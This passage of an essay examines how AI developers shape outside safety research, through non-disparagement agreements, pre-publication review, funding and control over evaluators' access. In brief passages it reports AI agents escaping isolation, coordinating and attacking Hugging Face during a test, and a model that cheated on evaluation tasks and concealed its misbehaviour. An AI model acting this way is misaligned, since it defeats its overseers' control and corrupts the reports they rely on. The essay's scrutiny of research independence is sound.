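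Developers can also reasonably argue that review prevents harm. A security reviewer may remove instructions that would help criminals, and a lawyer may spot a false accusation. Disclosure wouldn't stop reviewers from doing this. A company can say that it withheld six papers last year, three for security reasons, without revealing their contents. If the company has only one small team working on a sensitive topic, the number might give something away, so it could report one total for all its research instead.

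A more serious risk is that companies would try to keep the number low. They could discourage staff from starting awkward studies, or call the results an internal memo instead of a paper. Readers would then lose studies that might otherwise have passed review. It's hard to know how often this would happen, since companies already have commercial reasons to avoid such studies.

A useful disclosure statement for a single paper could be very short. The authors might write that the company's legal and communications teams read the draft and could have stopped its publication, that these teams asked for changes to two paragraphs but not to the results, and that four of the six authors own shares in the company. But the same teams would review this statement and could delete it. Authors could resist this more easily if the conference or journal refused to publish the paper without the statement.

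## Agreements not to criticise a developer

A developer can review a researcher's papers only while the researcher works there, but a non-disparagement agreement can stop people from criticising the company years after they leave. Until May 2024 few outsiders knew that AI developers used these agreements, partly because some agreements forbade the people who signed them from mentioning them.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

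Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment on LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He believed this had cost him his shares in the company, about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI. Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He still had to keep the company's secrets, as he had agreed when he joined.

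Six days later the news site Vox published the first report on the agreement itself, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Piper wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

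Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, and at a start-up it can be worth far more than their salary. OpenAI was therefore asking people to give up their right to criticise it to keep something they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Vox's second report, on 22 May, used leaked documents to show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign a release, which most did. A separation letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

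One former employee refused to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him that he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can't sell their shares on the stock market and have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. If excluded, he would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them.

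This second threat makes OpenAI's public statements less reassuring. After Piper's first report, the company said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. That may well be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and the company could block people from selling their equity without cancelling it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, saying that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and that he hadn't known about it. But Vox found his signature on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity, which allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could sell in a tender offer. Altman may have signed without reading every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer,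 who had signed the separation letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

On 23 May, OpenAI promised former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. OpenAI also said it would remove those terms from its standard exit documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

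OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It could have released these people too and still kept its own promise to them. The exception probably matters most for senior staff, who have the bargaining power to get a promise in return and whose criticism would tell outsiders the most. Piper wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by Adam Scholl, that she thought the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably also the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. OpenAI's statement did not include the names or number of people affected.

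### Anthropic's agreements

In July 2024 people asked whether Anthropic had used similar agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied on LessWrong that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

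In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda describes signing a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic, where he worked for six months before leaving in mid-2022. He received cash for signing and had no equity that the company could threaten to take away. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered turning the money down. When the agreements became a public issue, he asked Anthropic to release him from both the non-disparagement clause and the duty to keep it secret, and it did.

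Anthropic's method was much milder than OpenAI's, since people who refused to sign missed out on a payment but lost nothing they already had. In both cases, though, someone who has signed a secret agreement can't tell outsiders why they are silent. McCandlish wrote that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. At least one former employee disputed this and said that his agreement had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then said that Anthropic wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements.

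Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main policy on catastrophic risks, now includes a promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If Anthropic does offer someone an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not cover safety concerns, and the person may disclose that it exists.

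Anthropic's commitment is good, but it may not cover all criticism. For example, a former employee might want to publish a study showing that Anthropic's products put people out of work, and it isn't obvious that this counts as a safety concern. Anthropic can also change the policy, although its board must approve any change and the company has promised to publish it.

Other developers have promised less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, rates companies on whether they clearly state that their agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety problems. AIWI reports that in the institute's January 2026 index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0. A zero means that the company hasn't disclosed any such protection. It doesn't show that the company makes people sign restrictive agreements.

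### How a hidden agreement affects research

Former OpenAI employees now work for external evaluators, government institutes and rival developers. Suppose one who agreed not to criticise OpenAI compares models from five companies and finds that OpenAI's is the least safe. She can publish the result and risk a lawsuit, soften the wording, or leave OpenAI out of the comparison. If she softens the wording or leaves OpenAI out, readers may assume she had no strong criticism to make.

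OpenAI's agreement may not have forbidden honest research. It covered disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a careful evaluation has a different purpose. But the agreement also made the employee liable for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach. A researcher would have to be very sure of her reading of the contract to risk that liability, and even a lawsuit she won could be expensive.

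A competing interests statement that lists an author's shares in a company, but leaves out her agreement not to criticise it, can greatly understate her reason to be careful. If a researcher has $1 million in vested equity and her critical paper cuts the company's value by 4%, she loses $40,000. If the company can also cancel her equity for criticising it, she could lose the full $1 million.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of these agreements, argued in the comments on the canary post that they probably had little effect on most evaluators and officials. Criticising companies by name isn't usually part of their job, and they already have a reason to avoid it because they don't want to look partisan. Several of these jobs also require people to give up their equity. Another commenter replied that such people do occasionally feel compelled to speak out about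 a company, and that a hidden incentive to keep quiet matters a great deal then. Hilton agreed that his first comment had been too strong. It seems to me that the reply is right about only a small number of statements, which are the ones readers would most want to hear.

### What silence can show

The canary post proposed a way to find out which former OpenAI staff were still bound by non-disparagement agreements. It asked those who weren't to say so publicly. As more people did, the silence of the others would become stronger evidence that they were still bound. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that the government has never forced it to hand over customer data. If the company later receives a secret order to do so, it can't announce this, but it can delete the statement.

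One list named more than 500 people who might have signed an agreement not to criticise a developer. Five had publicly reported being released, and another seven had said they were never bound. At least 488 had said nothing, but a rough calculation shows that their silence is weak evidence that they were bound. Suppose exactly 500 people were on the list and half were still bound. Of the 250 who were free to speak, 12 did. The chance that a silent person was bound would then be 250 in 488, or 51%, barely more than the 50% chance before anyone spoke. If 225 of the 250 had spoken, only 275 people would have been silent, and the chance would have been 91%.

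People who were free to speak had several reasons not to. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, but noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so announcing the release would have revealed the agreement. OpenAI gave this person permission to mention it when asked, but others may not have thought to ask. Hilton suggested that some people didn't want to be associated with a controversy, or didn't think the matter was important because they had no wish to criticise their old employer.

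Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the release all later told her that they had been released. She hadn't heard from anyone whom OpenAI had refused to release, apart from people with mutual agreements. This is a small sample, but someone still bound would have had a good reason to contact her anonymously. If she was right, most of the silent people on the list were free to criticise OpenAI.

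The post's best-known examples also turned out to be unreliable. It named nine former employees in safety and policy jobs who might be bound, but later removed four of them, according to a note. Three of the four had never signed: Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fourth, Beth Barnes of METR, had signed but had recently been released. So at least three of the nine were suspected over an agreement they never signed. Naming them did help to correct the mistakes, because they could reply.

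Hilton also thought that the post read the contract too broadly when it described the agreement as banning anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. The post based this on a clause about interfering with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, which Hilton took to be about stealing business relationships. The post now includes a note that describes his objection and acknowledges that he may be right.

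#### Agreements that people ignored or forgot

An agreement not to criticise a developer may have little effect on what a signer says. Hilton thought that some signers might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed the clause.

Barnes said she had signed an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, but assumed it didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, which she sold in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. The agreement probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted to be known for keeping her promises so that developers would trust her with confidential information.

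Barnes thought other pressures did more to discourage criticism. One was the ordinary duty of confidentiality, which covers anything a person saw inside the company. Companies can also punish a critic informally, for example by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts. This is only one person's account, and Barnes runs an organisation that depends on good relations with developers, but the account doesn't flatter her or the companies.

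The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had publicly criticised the company or its industry while working there. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say it. According to KJZZ, the three warned in an open letter that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Even if OpenAI is right that it didn't fire them for speaking out, colleagues who don't know the details might decide that criticism would harm their careers, and removing a clause against criticism from the exit documents doesn't prevent that.

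### Declaring an agreement in a paper

Journals and conferences could ask authors whether they have agreed not to criticise an organisation that the paper could affect. Authors with such an agreement could use one or two sentences to name the organisation and say when the agreement ends and whether it exempts safety concerns.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the September 2026 paper on automated AI research, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he is one of the five people still listed in the canary post. This doesn't establish that he ever signed a non-disparagement agreement, but a one-line declaration would settle the question.

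If an agreement not to criticise a developer is secret, an author asked whether they have one cannot answer without breaking the contract or lying. A journal could avoid this by letting authors either confirm that they have no such agreement or leave the line blank, and then printing the names of those who confirmed.

This is the canary method again, but it should work much better because everyone gets the question at the same time. Former employees would no longer have to start a public discussion about their old employer just to say that they are free to criticise it. If 90% of the free authors answered, a blank would be strong evidence of an agreement, as in the calculation above. Some free authors would still leave the question blank out of carelessness or on principle, so an editor should ask about any blank before readers draw conclusions.

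A company might claim that leaving the line blank reveals the agreement. One commenter on the canary post, who isn't a lawyer, found it hard to imagine OpenAI winning a lawsuit against someone for failing to lie, but warned that companies could write future contracts to counter this method. Warrant canaries can work because governments have limited power to force people to speak, but a private contract may be able to require a particular statement. Courts might not enforce a contract that required people to deny its existence, but few researchers would want to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

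It would be simpler if companies let people disclose these agreements, as Anthropic now promises to do. Authors could then answer truthfully, and readers wouldn't have to interpret blank answers. The change wouldn't reveal any technical secrets, so it's hard to see a good safety reason for refusing.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI (eleven) and Google DeepMind (two) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

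The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, to create anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. The last request goes well beyond non-disparagement, because it would sometimes protect people who reveal what they had promised to keep secret.

Neel Nanda signed the letter as a current DeepMind employee. He seems to have still been bound by his secret agreement with Anthropic at the time, since he asked to be released only after the later discussion of Anthropic's contracts began. Readers of the letter could not have known that one of the people asking companies to drop these agreements was probably under one himself.

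OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous employee hotline it had set up that April. A hotline for reporting problems inside the company doesn't help someone who wants to publish a paper about them.

### Reporting a danger and publishing criticism

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, often to a public authority, so they are less useful to a researcher who wants to publish criticism. In a July 2024 complaint, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. An agreement that allows reports to the SEC could follow those rules and still ban a critical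 blog post.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman, saying he was concerned that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many employees had asked for permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023. The second question is a good one because an employee who needs the company's permission to report it to the government may decide not to report it at all. AIWI knows of no public action by the SEC on the complaint.

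OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, which states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI reviewed the policy and warned that its protection against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

California has since passed SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law sets transparency rules for developers of the most advanced AI models and includes whistleblower protections. At the federal level, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. AIWI's case study describes the bill as still moving through Congress, with a companion bill in the House.

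The federal bill would ban retaliation against employees who disclose AI risks and make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable. It would protect good-faith reports of security vulnerabilities and some other problems. Whistleblowers could take their claims to federal court instead of private arbitration, where companies can more easily keep a dispute quiet. Those who won could receive double back pay and their legal costs.

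A former employee who tells a regulator that a developer skipped a test for dangerous capabilities is a typical whistleblower. One who publishes a paper arguing, from public documents alone, that the test is badly designed hasn't reported any wrongdoing or revealed a secret. A law written for whistleblowers might therefore not protect the second employee, although a non-disparagement agreement could still apply to the paper.

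OpenAI promised in 2024 to drop its non-disparagement terms, but this didn't change the law. AIWI cites Lawfare, a legal publication, which pointed out that the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such agreements would also allow any other developer to do so. A researcher who wants to publish criticism of a former employer therefore still depends largely on what that employer has promised.

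## Outside researchers who depend on developers for access or money

A researcher who has never worked for a developer may still need its permission to publish. External evaluators often test a model before its release, and only the developer can give them access that early. The developer can set conditions on what they see, how long they can test it and what they may publish. If it dislikes the result, it can decline to work with them on the next model.

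In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on a schedule that depended heavily on OpenAI. METR received an early version on 4 November and another on the 7th, which OpenAI later confirmed was the final version. On the 12th OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's answers about several things it couldn't test, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR published a summary of those answers and said it had not verified them.

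An evaluator can avoid much of this dependence if anyone can download the model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since 2023, twelve of them produced in partnership with developers. The three without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR also occasionally tests other models without the developer's involvement, but only after release, so it can't warn anyone beforehand.

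In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early evaluations as informal pilots. It wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access, but did not yet have them. Without such commitments, an evaluator has to consider how each report might affect its future access.

A developer that gives an outside evaluator access may also pay the evaluator, provide free computing credits, or require a confidentiality agreement that limits what the evaluator can reveal. The developer may have rights over the report too. If it can only check facts, it can point out errors, but the evaluator decides what to change. A right of redaction lets the developer remove particular information, and a right of approval lets it block publication. A reader who knows only that the developer "reviewed" a report can't tell which of these rights it had.

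Some conditions on access are sensible, because a careless evaluator could do real damage with a model whose safeguards have been reduced. After security incidents in outside organisations' test environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Developers can set security conditions like these without controlling the findings.

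### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create this benchmark (a standard test) of very hard mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI announced in December that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

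Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch had approached several possible funders before reaching the agreement. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. It would get those problems without the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.

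Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement, but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. Epoch then updated its paper to mention OpenAI, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see solutions. Readers learned this from the later clarification.

Epoch did not name the funder in its November announcement, which it could have postponed until OpenAI allowed the disclosure. For about a month, readers had no reason to think that an AI company had paid for the test.

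Many of the mathematicians knew nothing about OpenAI, although Epoch says the contract left it free to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch admits that it should have communicated with them more systematically. The Decoder, citing a post on LessWrong, reports that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most believed only Epoch would use them. A mathematician who objected to helping an AI company would have wanted to know about the sponsor before writing a problem.

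OpenAI's access to solutions also made the o3 score harder to trust. A developer with the answers could train a model on them or use them to choose between versions. Epoch did not accuse OpenAI of doing either. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the problems it was holding back (The Decoder).

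Fifty problems are enough to catch a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems would usually solve between 7 and 18 of the 50. A model that can solve only 2% would usually solve three at most, so Epoch could easily tell the two models apart, but one that can solve 20% would usually solve between 5 and 15, which overlaps heavily with the first range.

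OpenAI has since commissioned more difficult problems from Epoch. Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to tell the public without being asked. It also disclosed that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Support us* now lists the date and amount of every donation of at least $70,000. This is more detail than most research groups publish, but such a list would not have revealed the FrontierMath contract, which was a paid commission rather than a donation.

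### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

METR has been unusually open about OpenAI's power over its reports. METR began its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a "Note on independence", where it wrote that "OpenAI’s comms and legal team required review and approval of this post." METR had also signed what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement.

In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but would not have approval over conclusions about safety. METR said the review had not led it to change any "conclusions, takeaways or tone", and that it was free to publish anything based only on access that had since become public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had "the legal right to block us from sharing conclusions about risk" that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation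 as robust formal oversight.

An informal understanding works only if the people who made it honor it. If METR found something that threatened a major product launch, OpenAI's lawyers could invoke the written contract instead, and METR would have little to rely on. The medical editors' 2001 statement would have ruled out a paper on such terms.

METR's GPT-5 report from August 2025 also had a note on independence. On LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of the questions METR had asked OpenAI about the model, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. His list is more useful than a bare statement that METR had made redactions, because readers can judge whether the missing material sounds important.

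When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI again required review and approval, and METR's note was almost identical. The terms mattered more this time because METR's measurement was inconclusive. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, if METR counted them as successes.

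METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can't be sure that METR would have been free to publish the opposite conclusion from the same information, because OpenAI could have blocked it if those scores weren't public.

There is some evidence that OpenAI didn't use its review to hide bad news. The published report says that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, and that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. A company that wanted to protect the model's reputation would probably have objected to both statements.

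### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has asked METR to review its written arguments that its models are safe, which is a different task from testing a model. The arrangement began with a pilot in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside METR's review and a review by its own staff.

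For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version it planned to publish. It asked METR to comment publicly on what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

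METR found the redactions small and on balance justified. They mostly concerned technical details about training that could help competitors. Two mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this kind of information, and Anthropic added to the public version that it had shared the estimate and details with METR.

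Most disclosure statements don't show whether a company has removed trade secrets or embarrassing results. Under this arrangement, METR, an outside organisation, had read the report both with and without the material Anthropic removed, so it could say which kind of material that was. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement, and METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of questions. Another of METR's requests was about whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

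Both the report and METR's review went through several drafts. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says Anthropic fixed many of the problems it had raised. A review should lead to such fixes, but readers saw only the published version and the issue counts, so they couldn't check whether METR had dropped any criticism that still applied.

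In March 2026, METR reviewed another of Anthropic's sabotage reports, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again read the unredacted report and commented on the planned redactions (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)). Two months later, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

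METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the expected changes. It recommended that readers use the first and included an appendix on how the two differed. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made any corrections, which wasn't possible with the pilot.

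### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI then invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

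Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it free model use that METR valued at roughly $400,000. The agreed scope consisted of seven specific questions and dates that OpenAI had set. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack, so METR could explain what the agents did but not judge how well the company responded.

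METR had about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, the kind of direct access to primary data that ICMJE now wants academic authors to have. OpenAI first planned to host the investigators for two days. After METR sent it drafts that raised questions and described gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. A developer that wants the public to believe an investigation needs the investigators, which gives them some power to ask for more.

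OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report, but METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This works somewhat like a warrant canary. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe it, METR could have changed the statement without revealing what was removed.

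METR also edited the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. In June it had said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report led to no changes in tone. METR may have accepted good advice, but readers can't see the earlier wording.

METR wrote in a footnote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. Few researchers admit this much about why they might have been careful. Funding disclosure rules would not have required this statement, because the pressure came from the prospect of losing access.

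OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said that METR and Redwood would publish an "independent report". METR had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. Readers might easily assume from the word "independent" that METR had confirmed OpenAI's account.

METR had a different arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose. METR says the companies had no editorial control. These are the main differences:

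| METR's work | What the developer could control | What METR disclosed about changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the whole post | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report | Redactions to Anthropic's own report | Number of issues in an earlier draft |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | Which non-public materials METR received | Both versions of the review |
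| First Frontier Risk Report | Release of non-public evidence | No editorial control by the companies |
| Hugging Face investigation | Scope, and redaction of non-public information | Edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

METR also has rules for its own staff, who should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only the people who work on an evaluation know which unreleased model it involves, and everyone else uses a codename such as "playful-panda" (METR). The rules make developers more willing to share information, but a METR employee who appears relaxed about a company in public may know something worrying that they can't mention.

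### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and does not accept funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months (METR's *Updates*). The $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of that, so METR could probably have paid for them if OpenAI had asked. A small university team couldn't, and might be able to do the study only if the credits were free.

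Apollo Research, another external evaluator, thinks developers should pay for evaluations. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for the market price of its work, partly because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and doesn't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't help evaluate it.

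A contract at a market price is easy for readers to understand, and it doesn't make the evaluator feel indebted to the developer. But an evaluator that depends on such contracts may lose income if it upsets its clients. METR's approach removes that risk, but a developer could still stop providing access. Apollo faces both risks, since a client that ends a contract will probably end access too.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments. An evaluator's income would then depend less on pleasing any one company. The plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, help start the fund. Someone outside the companies would still need to choose the evaluators, because otherwise the companies could together avoid the most critical ones.

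Donors can also have ties to developers. Epoch lists about $47.8 million in funding since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot risk report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Epoch and has recommended grants to METR. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

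A funding statement that names only the foundation would not reveal these ties. They don't show that Anthropic has any influence over the grants, and people who worry about AI often fund both safety research and companies they hope will be careful. METR can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". That wording doesn't mention investors, or former employees who still own shares. METR has a fuller conflict of interest policy, and it promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove in its company assessments.

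### Government institutes and evaluator standards

A government institute may need early access from a developer, even though it doesn't need the developer's money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Anthropic's safeguards against misuse under agreements with the company (Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*). UK AISI doesn't appear to publish a general policy on whether developers can review, delay or change its results. Its agreements may contain firm protections, but readers of its reports can't easily tell.

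UK AISI points readers to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, in which the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. The institute also asks evaluators to explain what kind of use they tested, because a result for ordinary users may not apply to skilled attackers. This advice helps readers interpret a result, but they would also need to know the terms of access to tell whether other results are missing.

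METR has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1 (METR's *Careers*). Developers have also described their own practices in a Frontier Model Forum report, which covers how companies arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". That wording lets the companies decide when an assessment is appropriate.

A useful standard could require every evaluator to publish the facts that METR gave in its Hugging Face report: payment, the value of any credits, who set the scope, who could redact or block the text, and what changed after review. Before work starts, the evaluator should also have to negotiate the right to disclose these terms. Epoch had no such right when it announced FrontierMath, and by then it was too late to negotiate one.

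### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It isn't clear what these evaluators will have the right to publish. They could see far more than they would by testing a finished model, but almost all of it will be non-public. If the company can redact all non-public information, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face report, evaluators might be able to publish very little of what they learn.

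METR has already tried this kind of work on a small scale. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. That October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI involving one person from METR and one from Redwood. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and METR announced both.

A fixed delay, like the one the medical editors accepted for patents, would give a company time to fix such a vulnerability without letting it suppress the finding. The evaluators could also have the right to announce immediately that they had found a serious problem, without describing it.

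Anthropic has agreed to work with METR on an independent review of three security incidents involving its models. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress asked whether Anthropic would commit to publishing METR's findings in full, and by what date. They would not have needed to ask if Anthropic and METR had already published an agreement giving METR the right to release the findings.

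## What studies show about sponsorship and the effects of disclosure

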